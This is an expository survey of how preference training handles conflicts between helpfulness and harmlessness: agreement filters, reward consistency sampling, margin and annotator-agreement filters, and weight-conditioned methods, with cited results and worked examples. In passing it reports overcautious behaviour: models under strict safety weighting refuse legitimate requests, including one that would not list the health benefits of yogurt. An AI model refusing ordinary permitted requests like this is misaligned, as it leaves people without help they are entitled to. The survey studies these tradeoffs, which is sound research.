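# What models learn about value tradeoffs when conflict cases are filtered from training

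## Preference data, competing objectives and conflict cases

In preference training, developers take a language model that can already write fluent text, collect comparisons between pairs of its responses, and adjust it to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. A good response often needs several qualities that can conflict. An answer to a medical question, for example, should be accurate, clear, kind and cautious, and more of one can mean less of another. Developers who want clean data sometimes keep only the comparisons in which one response is better on every quality, or on which all the labellers agree. The remaining data has no examples of giving up some safety for usefulness, or some usefulness for safety, even though users will still make requests that require these tradeoffs.

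### How preference training works

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which one the labeller preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train and show them to a person. Labelling forms often offer five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training, and many teams replace the human labeller with another model. He also points out that the preferred response need not be good, only better than the other one.

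Preference datasets differ in what labellers judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes two datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Each pair was labelled for only one of these objectives, so the labels alone could not show whether the two favoured different replies. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the same pair, so the labels show when the two conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single combined question leaves crowdworkers to resolve the tension between the objectives themselves, and confuses them.

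Developers then usually fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

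Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. The language model is then trained to increase its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Lambert complains in *Lecture 8*, one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste together. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models*, found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on one.

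Rafailov and colleagues showed that direct preference optimization (DPO) can replace the separate reward model with a score computed from the language model itself. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula turns preference training into ordinary classification. Each step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger when the model ranks the loser higher. The formula in DPO, as in RLHF, includes which response the labeller chose but not why.

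### Two scores and a difference vector

Suppose each response has a helpfulness score $h$ and a harmlessness score $s$, with higher being better on both. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference vector is the first response's scores minus the second's:

$$d = \big(h(y_1) - h(y_2),\; s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big)$$

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, used public reward models to score replies in this way. One of their prompts came from someone who wanted to get a person's address, phone number and email from social media accounts. Three versions of a small Llama model replied:

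| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: declines, then suggests a friend request or a direct message | −0.14 | 16.25 |
| B: declines, and calls taking personal data without consent a serious violation of privacy | −6.72 | 20.38 |
| C: declines, and asks whether there is anything else | −11.94 | 15.56 |

Comparing A with C gives $d = (11.80,\ 0.69)$. If A is the preferred response, this is an agreement pair, meaning the preferred response is better on every objective considered. Comparing A with B gives $d = (6.58,\ -4.13)$. This is a conflict pair, meaning each response is better on at least one objective. Anyone who cares at all about both objectives will choose A over C. The choice between A and B depends on the labeller's exchange rate, which is how much of one objective the labeller gives up for a unit of the other. The scores do not determine that rate, because they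 come from two separate reward models with separate units.

An agreement filter is any rule that keeps pairs like A–C for training and drops pairs like A–B. It removes pairs but not prompts, so the filtered data can still contain many requests for private information.

Conflict pairs can be common in preference data. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports how often two reward models ranked the same two responses alike, using responses from a model not yet optimised for either objective. On dialogue, the reward models agreed less often than the 50% expected from chance, and on summaries of forum posts they agreed close to 50% of the time. A strict filter would discard about half of such data or more.

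Tied ratings make it harder to count conflict pairs. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between answers to clinical questions and also rated each answer for safety. Over 5,162 votes, the chosen answer was less safe by the same clinician's rating in 4.0% of cases, and no safer in 46.0%. Most of the pairs without a safety advantage were therefore ties, which are neither agreement pairs nor conflict pairs in the strict sense. How a filter treats ties can affect dataset size more than how it treats open conflict.

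### Three meanings of conflict

Researchers use the word "conflict" for objectives that pull apart, for annotators who disagree, and sometimes for labels that are simply wrong.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and safety with the question of how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. A single careful labeller will mark the full answer as more helpful and the refusal as safer, and both labels will be correct.

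Annotator disagreement means different people labelling the same pair differently, and it can happen even with only one objective. In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025, and asks which is better. Reasonable readers will disagree. They also disagree on more serious questions. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences, while two people guessing at random would match about half the time.

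Every large dataset also contains plain errors, as when a tired annotator misreads a response or clicks on the wrong one. Ji and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if a sample passed at least 80% of checks by GPT-4, then at least 85% of checks by human inspectors, and if a final sample was more than 85% consistent with the researchers' own standards. A batch could pass all three stages with more than one label in ten still wrong by those standards.

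A filter may fail to separate pairs that contain a tradeoff from pairs that don't, because both can have score differences with opposite signs. Vu and colleagues give the example of a request for a US senator's home address. One pair compares a response that supplies a purported address with a refusal, with $d = (10.09,\ -45.38)$. Another compares two refusals that end in the same sentence, with $d = (-0.25,\ 2.69)$. A rule based on signs drops both pairs, although only the first contains a tradeoff. A minimum size for the differences would separate them, but win-or-loss labels have no size, and where scores exist someone still has to choose the cut-off.

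The causes also overlap. A real tradeoff can make annotators disagree, because people who weigh the values differently will choose differently. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that even one person may have no decisive answer to a comparison, because they may hold several priorities, each with real authority. If the form forces them to choose anyway, someone checking the label later may mistake it for carelessness or noise.

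Labeling errors also let some real conflicts pass the filter. Suppose each of the two labels on a pair is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one label is then wrong in $2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85$, or about 26%, of pairs. A single wrong label makes agreement look like conflict and vice versa, so the filter drops the true agreement pairs in this group and keeps the true conflict pairs. The 15% is only an illustration, but it suggests that "agreement-only" data built from human labels will usually contain some tradeoffs, with labels that are partly due to chance.

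### Conflict pairs and dilemmas

A conflict pair is defined by two particular responses, whereas a dilemma is a situation in which no available response is best on every objective. A prompt can therefore produce a conflict pair without posing a dilemma. Vu and colleagues include the question "How can a book protect head when riding?", with responses scored for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. A response that said a book can help "to a degree" scored 30 for truthfulness and 41 for honesty. Another, which promised a surprising amount of cushioning, scored 33 and 37. These two form a conflict pair because each scored higher on one objective, though the differences are small. A further response, which said that a book is no substitute for a proper helmet, scored 46 and 64 and also beat both of the others on helpfulness and instruction following, so the question posed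 no dilemma.

The request for the senator's address looks more like a genuine conflict. The reply with the address scored 9.63 for helpfulness, while the refusals scored between −0.46 and 1.48. On harmlessness, the refusals scored higher by about 40 points or more. It is hard to imagine a reply that provides the address and is as safe as a refusal. Still, more sampling could reveal a better response, and no finite sample can prove that none exists.

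Whether two responses form a conflict pair also depends on what annotators count as helpful. One prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other declines and recommends a lawyer. The annotators judged the second response both more helpful and less harmful, so this is an agreement pair. Another prompt asks how to break into a government database. Both responses give hacking advice, but the annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful, so this is a conflict pair. A dangerous prompt therefore does not guarantee a conflict pair, and a conflict pair is weak evidence of how good the best available response would have been.

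### Underdetermined and brittle verdicts

A developer trains a model only on agreement pairs. A user then brings it a dilemma in which each of the two leading responses is better on one objective and worse on the other. Which response does the model give, and what determined the choice? The model can err in either direction. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* that models under overly strict safety constraints refuse legitimate requests, while overly permissive ones produce harmful content.

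The choice can go wrong in two ways. Behaviour is underdetermined when rules that fit the training data equally well lead to different choices. Liang and colleagues use a simple baseline rule that takes the more helpful response if both are safe and the more harmless one otherwise. A different rule might add the two scores, counting harmlessness double. Both rules reproduce every label in a set of agreement pairs, but if A and B above both count as safe, the baseline picks A and the weighted sum picks B.

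One way to test for this is to train several models on the same filtered data with different random seeds or starting models, check that they do equally well on held-out agreement pairs, and compare their answers to the same dilemmas. Divergent answers are good evidence of it, but unanimous answers are weaker evidence against it, because all the runs may share an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning method to favor one solution among several that fit equally well. Some differences between equally good fits also have no effect on how a reward model ranks responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Reward models that differ only in this way rank every pair alike, including pairs from dilemmas.

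A verdict is brittle when it changes with details that should not matter, such as the wording of the dilemma or the order of the options. Testing for brittleness takes only one trained model. The tester first repeats a single form of the dilemma to measure how much the answer varies by chance, then poses the dilemma in several equivalent forms, swaps the options, and counts the reversals. A verdict that passes this test can still be underdetermined by the training data, because another model trained on the same data may give the opposite answer just as consistently.

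People do not score perfectly on the brittleness test either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated how harmful prompts were, including pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The two ratings differed excessively in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. The rate was 5.0% for a pair about Goldman Sachs and 24.2% for a pair about a nuclear reactor.

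## How agreement filters work and what they do to trained models

The simplest agreement filter uses one reward model per objective to separate agreement pairs from conflict pairs. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about this filter, compares models trained with and without it, and presents a method for generating new pairs that pass it.

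### The reward consistency test

Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if its winner $y_w$ outscores its loser $y_l$ on each of $k$ objectives:

$$r_j(x, y_w) > r_j(x, y_l) \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k$$

Here $r_j$ is a reward model for objective $j$. A reward-consistent pair is an agreement pair according to the reward models' scores, though human labellers might disagree with those scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness, about 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, are not reward-consistent.

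One of the paper's examples is the question of whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings. Three sampled responses had these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1: says no, and explains the genetic risks and the law | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2: says that some cultures have practised it, and recommends a spouse from outside the family | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3: says only that it is not generally advisable | 0.4 | 1.0 |

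Response 1 beats response 2 on both objectives, so the filter keeps that pair. It drops the pair of 2 and 3 because response 2 is more helpful but less harmless. It also drops the pair of 1 and 3, the two best candidates, for the same reason. A label on this last pair, unlike one on the pair the filter keeps, would show whether the labeller accepts a slightly riskier answer (0.1 less harmlessness) in exchange for an explanation (0.2 more helpfulness).

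### What a conflict does to one training step

The proof concerns methods that train on several objectives together. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO in this way by giving each objective a fixed weight and training a separate model for each set of weights. Take two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a pair whose winner is the better response on objective 1. The training step for that pair is proportional to

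$$\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w) + \tfrac{w_2}{w_1}\,\Delta r_2\Big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score computed from the model in training and $\Delta r_2 = r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)$ is the winner's lead on objective 2. The second bracket gives the direction of the step, which is the same as in ordinary DPO, and the first factor gives its size. Objective 2 appears only in the size.

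If the weights are equal and the model currently gives the two responses the same score, the first factor is 0.5 without objective 2. The factor rises to 0.73 if the winner also leads by one point on objective 2 and falls to 0.27 if it trails by one point. Xu and colleagues state this as a lemma. If $G_1$ is the gradient for objective 1 alone and $\Delta G_2$ is the change from adding objective 2, then $G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \geq 0$ if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. Exact ties on objective 2 are an exception, because they satisfy the inequality but not the definition.

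The lemma is correct but narrow. The first factor is always positive, so a conflict pair still moves the model towards the winner on objective 1, but by a smaller step. The equivalence also depends on adding one objective at a time. With three objectives, the step size depends on $w_2 \Delta r_2 + w_3 \Delta r_3$, which can be positive even when one of the two leads is negative. And the lemma describes a single update on a single pair, so it does not predict how the trained model will respond to a prompt for which no response leads on every objective.

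### Generating pairs that pass

A filter that only discards pairs can leave too little data. Xu and colleagues therefore generate new pairs, in a procedure they call reward consistency sampling. For each prompt, they:

1. sample eight responses from the model as it was before preference training, and add the two original responses;
2. score all ten with a reward model for each objective;
3. compare every response with every other, which gives 45 possible pairs, and discard those that fail the test;
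4. keep the remaining pair with the largest score difference.

Step 4 uses the difference on the current objective if the developer trains for one objective after another, and a weighted sum of the differences if the developer trains for all of them at once. Some prompts yield no passing pair, but their share shrinks as the number of samples grows. The method adds modest compute time. For 10,000 prompts on eight GPUs, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40.

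One prompt in the data comes from a software developer who wants to get the most out of OpenAI's models. The preferred response in the original pair offered tips about fine-tuning and input data. The preferred response in the generated pair also includes advice to respect ethical guidelines and avoid producing harmful content. That advice raises the harmlessness score and barely reduces helpfulness, although the question posed little danger.

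### Results with and without the filter

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained copies of it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 as the helpfulness data, but the scores match the paper's UltraFeedback results.) They measured harmlessness as the share of replies to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, that a safety classifier labeled safe. They measured helpfulness by having GPT-4o compare each reply to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with a reply from the model before any preference training.

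| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Training on consistent pairs preserved the harmless rate, while training on inconsistent pairs cut it by more than half. The drop may be due to how the conflicts were labelled rather than to conflict pairs in general. This was a helpfulness dataset, so in each of the thousands of inconsistent pairs, the label favoured the response that was more helpful and less harmless. A dataset in which labellers sometimes chose the safer response might have had quite a different effect, but the experiment did not include one.

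Training on consistent pairs also improved helpfulness much less, by 7.5 points against 36.4 for the full data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subset may have been too small, but they do not report results for a random subset of the same size, which would have tested this. Results from their sampling method indirectly support the explanation. With generated pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts, the model reached a harmless rate of 84.4% and a win rate of 71.1%, nearly matching the helpfulness of training on all the original pairs without using any conflict pairs.

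An ablation on HelpSteer2 isolates the effect of the consistency test. Choosing from all candidates the pair with the largest helpfulness difference gave a 70.0% harmless rate and a 69.6% win rate. Choosing the pair by the same rule from only the consistent candidates gave 84.2% and 62.9%. Filtering therefore raised harmlessness by about 14 points and lowered helpfulness by about 7, even though the filtered data contained no example of trading one for the other.

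The abstract reports an average improvement of 23.07%, meaning percentage points, from training on both objectives at once with a mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback prompts. The average of the two scores rose from 63.60 to 86.67. Most of the gain was in harmlessness, which rose from 56.2% to 96.3%, while the win rate rose from 71.1% to 77.0%. A comparison method sampled responses and chose the pair with the largest average score difference in the same way, but skipped the consistency test, and its average was 82.04. New responses and reward-model labels therefore account for about 18 of the 23 points, and the consistency test for under 5.

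Two further results show that a developer who filters out conflicts still makes choices about the tradeoff. The first choice is the weighting in step 4. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model scored 97.5% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness. With a weight of 0.2, it scored 93.8% and 78.8%. Every pair in both datasets passed the agreement test, so the weights affected the model only by changing which of the passing pairs the researchers kept.

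The developer also chooses which objectives to test. Xu and colleagues trained a model for truthfulness after harmlessness and helpfulness. When they required consistency on truthfulness and harmlessness but not helpfulness, the harmless rate was 72.3%. When they left out harmlessness instead, it was 55.2%. Truthfulness hardly changed. An agreement pair can become a conflict pair when the developer adds another objective to the list.

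The filter made the outcome less dependent on the order of training. With the original data, each objective did better when it was trained last. Training for harmlessness first and helpfulness second gave 56.5% on harmlessness and 72.3% on helpfulness, while the reverse order gave 75.1% and 62.4%. With the generated pairs, the two orders ended within about 1.3 points of each other on both measures. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting, at least on these benchmarks.

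### Returning some conflict pairs

Xu and colleagues also mixed some inconsistent pairs from the original dataset back into the filtered data. In these pairs, the reward model had scored the winning response less than one point below the losing one.

| Share of inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4 | 71.1 |
| 5% | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| 10% | 82.1 | 73.0 |
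| 20% | 75.0 | 74.3 |

Up to 10%, the model lost about as much harmlessness as it gained in helpfulness. Between 10% and 20%, it lost 7 points of harmlessness for about 1 point of helpfulness. The table doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so the small differences in the first three rows may be noise. The threshold may also differ in other settings. The shift toward helpfulness is unsurprising because these pairs again came with labels that put helpfulness first. For future work, Xu and colleagues suggest a more selective policy that would keep inconsistent pairs for prompts where the objectives openly conflict.

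### Ranking pairs by divergence or margin

Other filters rank the pairs and keep the top of the list. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, consider datasets in which each pair has a label for only one aspect of quality, such as honesty. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to estimate which response is better on the aspects that nobody labelled. The preference divergence of a pair $z$ with a label for aspect $k$ is

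$$\text{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta \tilde r_{k'}(z)$$

where $\Delta \tilde r_{k'}(z)$ is the winner's estimated lead on aspect $k'$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A negative value means that the other aspects, taken together, favour the same response as the label. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values, often 30% of the data. The researchers also correct the reward models for their habit of scoring longer responses higher.

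This rule adds the leads together, so it can keep a conflict pair and drop an agreement pair. Suppose the response that wins on honesty leads by 0.9 and 0.8 on two other aspects and trails by 0.4 on a third. The pair's divergence is −1.3. A pair whose honesty winner leads by 0.2 on all three of those aspects has a divergence of −0.6, so the conflict pair ranks higher.

Zhang and colleagues found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They define conflict as arising mainly from poor data, "rather than inherent trade-offs". On that assumption, filtering cleans the dataset, and their results fit this well. A Llama 3.1 model trained on the 30% of pairs their filter selected won 21.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.2% for training on all pairs and 14.7% for training on a random 30%. When the researchers raised the level of conflict in the data from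 10% to 30%, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.1% to 16.4% with training on all pairs, but only from 26.1% to 24.7% with training on selected pairs. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made models worse than before preference training.

These results do not establish that the conflicts were errors. A label that most other aspects contradict could be a mistake, or it could be correct about a response that is more honest but less helpful. Either way, training on many such labels would push the model towards responses that are worse on most aspects and lower its overall win rate. The assumption that conflicts are errors is more plausible for UltraFeedback, whose aspects are instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, than for helpfulness and harmlessness on dangerous requests. The paper's theorem does not establish that conflicts are errors either, because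 it shows only that the selection rule minimises upper and lower bounds on a loss that already gives every aspect equal weight.

Margin filters use one overall score and keep pairs whose responses score far apart. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry model to show that the loss measured on a finite sample is closer to its expected value for pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences. In tests on three open models, filtering by this difference gave more accurate reward models and better RLHF results. It also improved results with DPO.

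A pair of replies can have a large score margin even when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Suppose for illustration that the overall score in Vu and colleagues' data is the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The reply with a senator's address then differs from the refusal by about 35 points, so a margin filter keeps that pair despite the plain conflict. The two refusals to give out someone's contact details, one with a suggestion and one with a warning about privacy, differ by about 2.5 points, so a filter with a cut-off of 5 would drop them. Margin filters can therefore keep lopsided tradeoffs while removing close ones, which are the most informative about a labeller's exchange rate. Developers can combine margin and agreement rules. When Xu and colleagues added a minimum score difference to their consistency test on a smaller model, both measures rose slightly.

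All of these rules work from the scores of the responses. Filters that remove pairs on which annotators disagree start from a different signal.

### Replacing a conflict with a better response

Two responses may form a conflict pair only because neither is very good. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace such pairs. Given response $a$, which is better on one objective, and response $b$, which is better on the other, the method looks for a response $c$ that beats $a$ and $b$ on both objectives. It then trains the model to prefer $c$ to each of them, which gives two agreement pairs.

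To find $c$, they first train one model for each objective with DPO. They generate candidates by mixing these models' next-word predictions in several proportions, then prompt the mixed model to criticise each candidate from the standpoint of each objective and write a revision. They score the revisions using the trained models and keep only those that outscore both original responses on every objective. If several pass, they choose the one with the highest average score.

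Before building this method, Li and colleagues tested how conflict pairs affect training. They drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were in conflict, trained models with a range of weights on the two objectives, and plotted the results on both. The outer edge of such a plot is the Pareto front, the set of outcomes from which neither objective can improve without a loss on the other. More conflict pairs lowered the front for every dataset and method they tried. With one method, the 90% sets left models close to where they had started. However, fewer conflict pairs also narrowed the range of outcomes the researchers could reach by changing the weights.

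A short calculation helps to explain both findings. The most basic way to train on two objectives is to add their DPO losses with weights $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Let $m$ be the model's score for $a$ minus its score for $b$. If both objectives favour $a$, the total loss is

$$-w_1 \log \sigma(m) - w_2 \log \sigma(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

and the weights cancel. If objective 1 favours $a$ and objective 2 favours $b$, the total is

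$$-w_1 \log \sigma(m) - w_2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(m) = w_1$. At equal weights, the conflict pair trains the model to be indifferent, so it contributes little to quality and takes the place of a pair that would. But conflict pairs are also the only ones through which the weights have any effect. With none in the data, this method would train the same model for every weighting. Li and colleagues offer a looser conjecture, that filtering makes the data less versatile.

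The reported improvements on BeaverTails averaged 2.1 points in helpfulness reward and 3.0 points in harmlessness reward. The search for better responses had mixed results. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same family as HelpSteer2, the new responses outscored the originals on both objectives, correctness and level of detail. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 points below that of the responses annotators had preferred for helpfulness. The new responses had passed the filter, but separate reward models did the final scoring, and their scores did not fully match the filter's.

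The strongest argument for filtering is that a model with little preference training often gives responses that it could improve on every objective at once, as with the question about using a book as a bicycle helmet. Training on such an improved answer then helps more than training on a choice between two poor ones. The argument weakens as responses improve, because once a model is near the Pareto front, further gains on one objective make another worse. It is also weaker for dangerous requests. The BeaverTails result is consistent with some of these requests having no answer that is best for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

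### What the evaluations leave out

Xu and colleagues measure harmlessness and helpfulness on separate sets of prompts. AdvBench contains requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers score only whether the reply is safe. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, and the judge is told to consider only how well a response addresses the question, even if the response is harmful. No response is scored on both objectives, so no test item requires the model to trade some of one for the other.

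A model can score well on both benchmarks by learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, refusing requests that look like AdvBench and answering everything else as fully as it can. The filtered models seem to have this useful skill. However, a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and two models with identical benchmark scores might respond to it in opposite ways. The published results would not show the difference. The sibling-marriage question in Xu and colleagues' training data is a similar but milder case.

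The filtered model was harmless less often on WildJailbreak, a harder set of harmful prompts, with a rate of 66.5% compared with 96.3% on AdvBench. It still did better than two comparison methods, which scored 59.9% and 53.5%. This test again measured only harmlessness, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests the models would refuse.

Averaging the two scores also assumes that a point of harmless rate is worth exactly a point of win rate, though the two have different units and a developer may care far more about one. Adding 20% inconsistent pairs made the model worse by this average, but a developer whose users rarely make dangerous requests might prefer that model. Zhang and colleagues' main measure is an overall win rate, from which readers cannot recover the balance between aspects.

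Some evaluations score both objectives on the same prompts, including those by Li and colleagues and by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, both on BeaverTails. This is a clear improvement because a refusal that raises the harmlessness score also lowers the helpfulness score. But the published curves average over many prompts, so a model that gives a cautious partial answer to every prompt can get the same average scores as one that refuses half and fully answers the rest. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare whole responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first, so its verdicts reflect a tradeoff the researchers chose.

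To test an agreement filter directly, researchers would train two models from the same starting point on equal amounts of data, one with conflict pairs and one without, and give both a set of dilemmas. Li and colleagues come closest with their equal-sized training sets, but they report average rewards and do not examine individual choices.

### Making the exchange rate an input

Some methods keep the conflict pairs and use weights that the developer or user sets for each objective. Chen and colleagues train on pairs of forum-post summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary is also the longer one, so quality and conciseness directly oppose each other. Their method computes a separate training direction for each objective and combines the directions using the weights. It then adjusts the result to help whichever objective would gain least, but caps this adjustment so that it never gives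 an objective more than its set weight.

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) assigns each UltraFeedback pair to the aspect on which the winner leads by the most, trains a small add-on module for each aspect, and merges the modules. A pair whose winner is much more honest but slightly less helpful becomes training data for honesty alone. The conflict pair is still used, but the honesty module is trained without the information that the winner was less helpful, so the balance between honesty and helpfulness depends on how the researchers merge the modules.

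Another option is to train a single model on many weightings and write the weights into the prompt. MO-ODPO, a 2025 method, draws random weights, puts them before the user's request, and samples a pair of responses. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the winner for a DPO step. A response that scores higher on every objective wins under any weighting. When each response scores higher on a different objective, the winner changes with the weights, and the model can learn to change its answer with them.

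*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports an attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model scored about the same whatever weights it was given for the objectives, and further training improved the scores without spreading them out. The researchers note that the method needs a starting model whose responses already differ on both objectives, because otherwise the same response wins under every weighting. They attribute the failure to their set-up, since the original work used a larger model and did report a spread.

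Their own method, MAESTRO, uses prefixes such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. During training, it shifts towards the weightings on which the model currently scores worst, rather than fixing in advance how often each appears. This matters because the best fixed choice varied by task. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but badly for humour and helpfulness.

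The researchers show how one model answered when asked which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game and called hunting exciting. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and obtaining a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer. The middle answer may well be better than the first for most people, so only the last step clearly sacrifices helpfulness. Still, the user can see what the weights do, which is not possible when the tradeoff is a by-product of the training data.

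The low agreement between the paper's reward models on dialogue comes to 26.0% of pairs for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, and 26.1% for BeaverTails, so an agreement filter using them would discard about three-quarters of the pairs. Estimates of conflict vary widely with the data and the way of scoring it:

| Source | Data | Objectives | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | New responses to HH-RLHF and BeaverTails prompts | Helpfulness, harmlessness | about 74% |
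| Xu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, harmlessness | about 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Forum-post summaries | Quality, conciseness | 60% |
| Li and colleagues | BeaverTails labels | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Several aspects of quality | nearly 30% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | Three to five attributes | 12–18% |

BeaverTails appears twice, with a conflict rate of 54% by its labels and 74% by reward models on new responses. Some of the conflicts that reward models find may be scoring errors. In the HH-RLHF experiments, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals high, but another that was held out of training scored them low. A filter built on the first reward model would rate a useful answer about yogurt as less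 harmless than a refusal and drop the pair as a conflict. Stated weights have the same weakness, because "80% harmless" means 80% of the weight is on whatever that reward model measures.

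## Removing examples on which annotators disagree

Developers can also filter preference data by whether the labellers agree. The simplest rule keeps a pair only if all the people who judged it chose the same response. The public version of HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, used a looser filter that removed pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Diverging Preferences*).

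Conflicts between objectives can survive such a rule because people can agree about a tradeoff, especially a lopsided one. About 60% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that Xu and colleagues tested were in conflict, and the tested pairs presumably came from this already filtered version. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. A conflict pair on which 90% of people would choose the same response survives with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%. A pair on which people split 60 to 40 survives 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases all three annotators belong to the minority. Like a margin filter, this rule removes mostly close tradeoffs.

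Some developers keep disputed pairs and overrule the label, usually with a reward model's verdict.

### The keep-or-flip rule in Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 40 million public preference pairs to train a family of reward models. They began with about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some of the labels using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled the rest after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. The researchers then trained two reward models on this data to use as filters. They trained the "gold" model only on human-verified labels. They trained the "best" model on the language models' labels and chose the version that most often matched the human ones.

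They then applied these models to tens of millions of further pairs. A pair kept its original label if the gold model and either the best model or a group of language models acting as judges agreed with that label. They discarded the other pairs, but for one experimental model they also recycled discarded pairs by swapping the winner and loser.

To test the rule, they sampled kept and flipped pairs and asked people to judge them. They repeated the test with other filters:

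| Filter | People agree with the label on kept pairs (%) | People agree with the new label on flipped pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models combined | 71 | 60 |
| Best model alone | 78 | 79 |
| Gold model alone | 84 | 88 |
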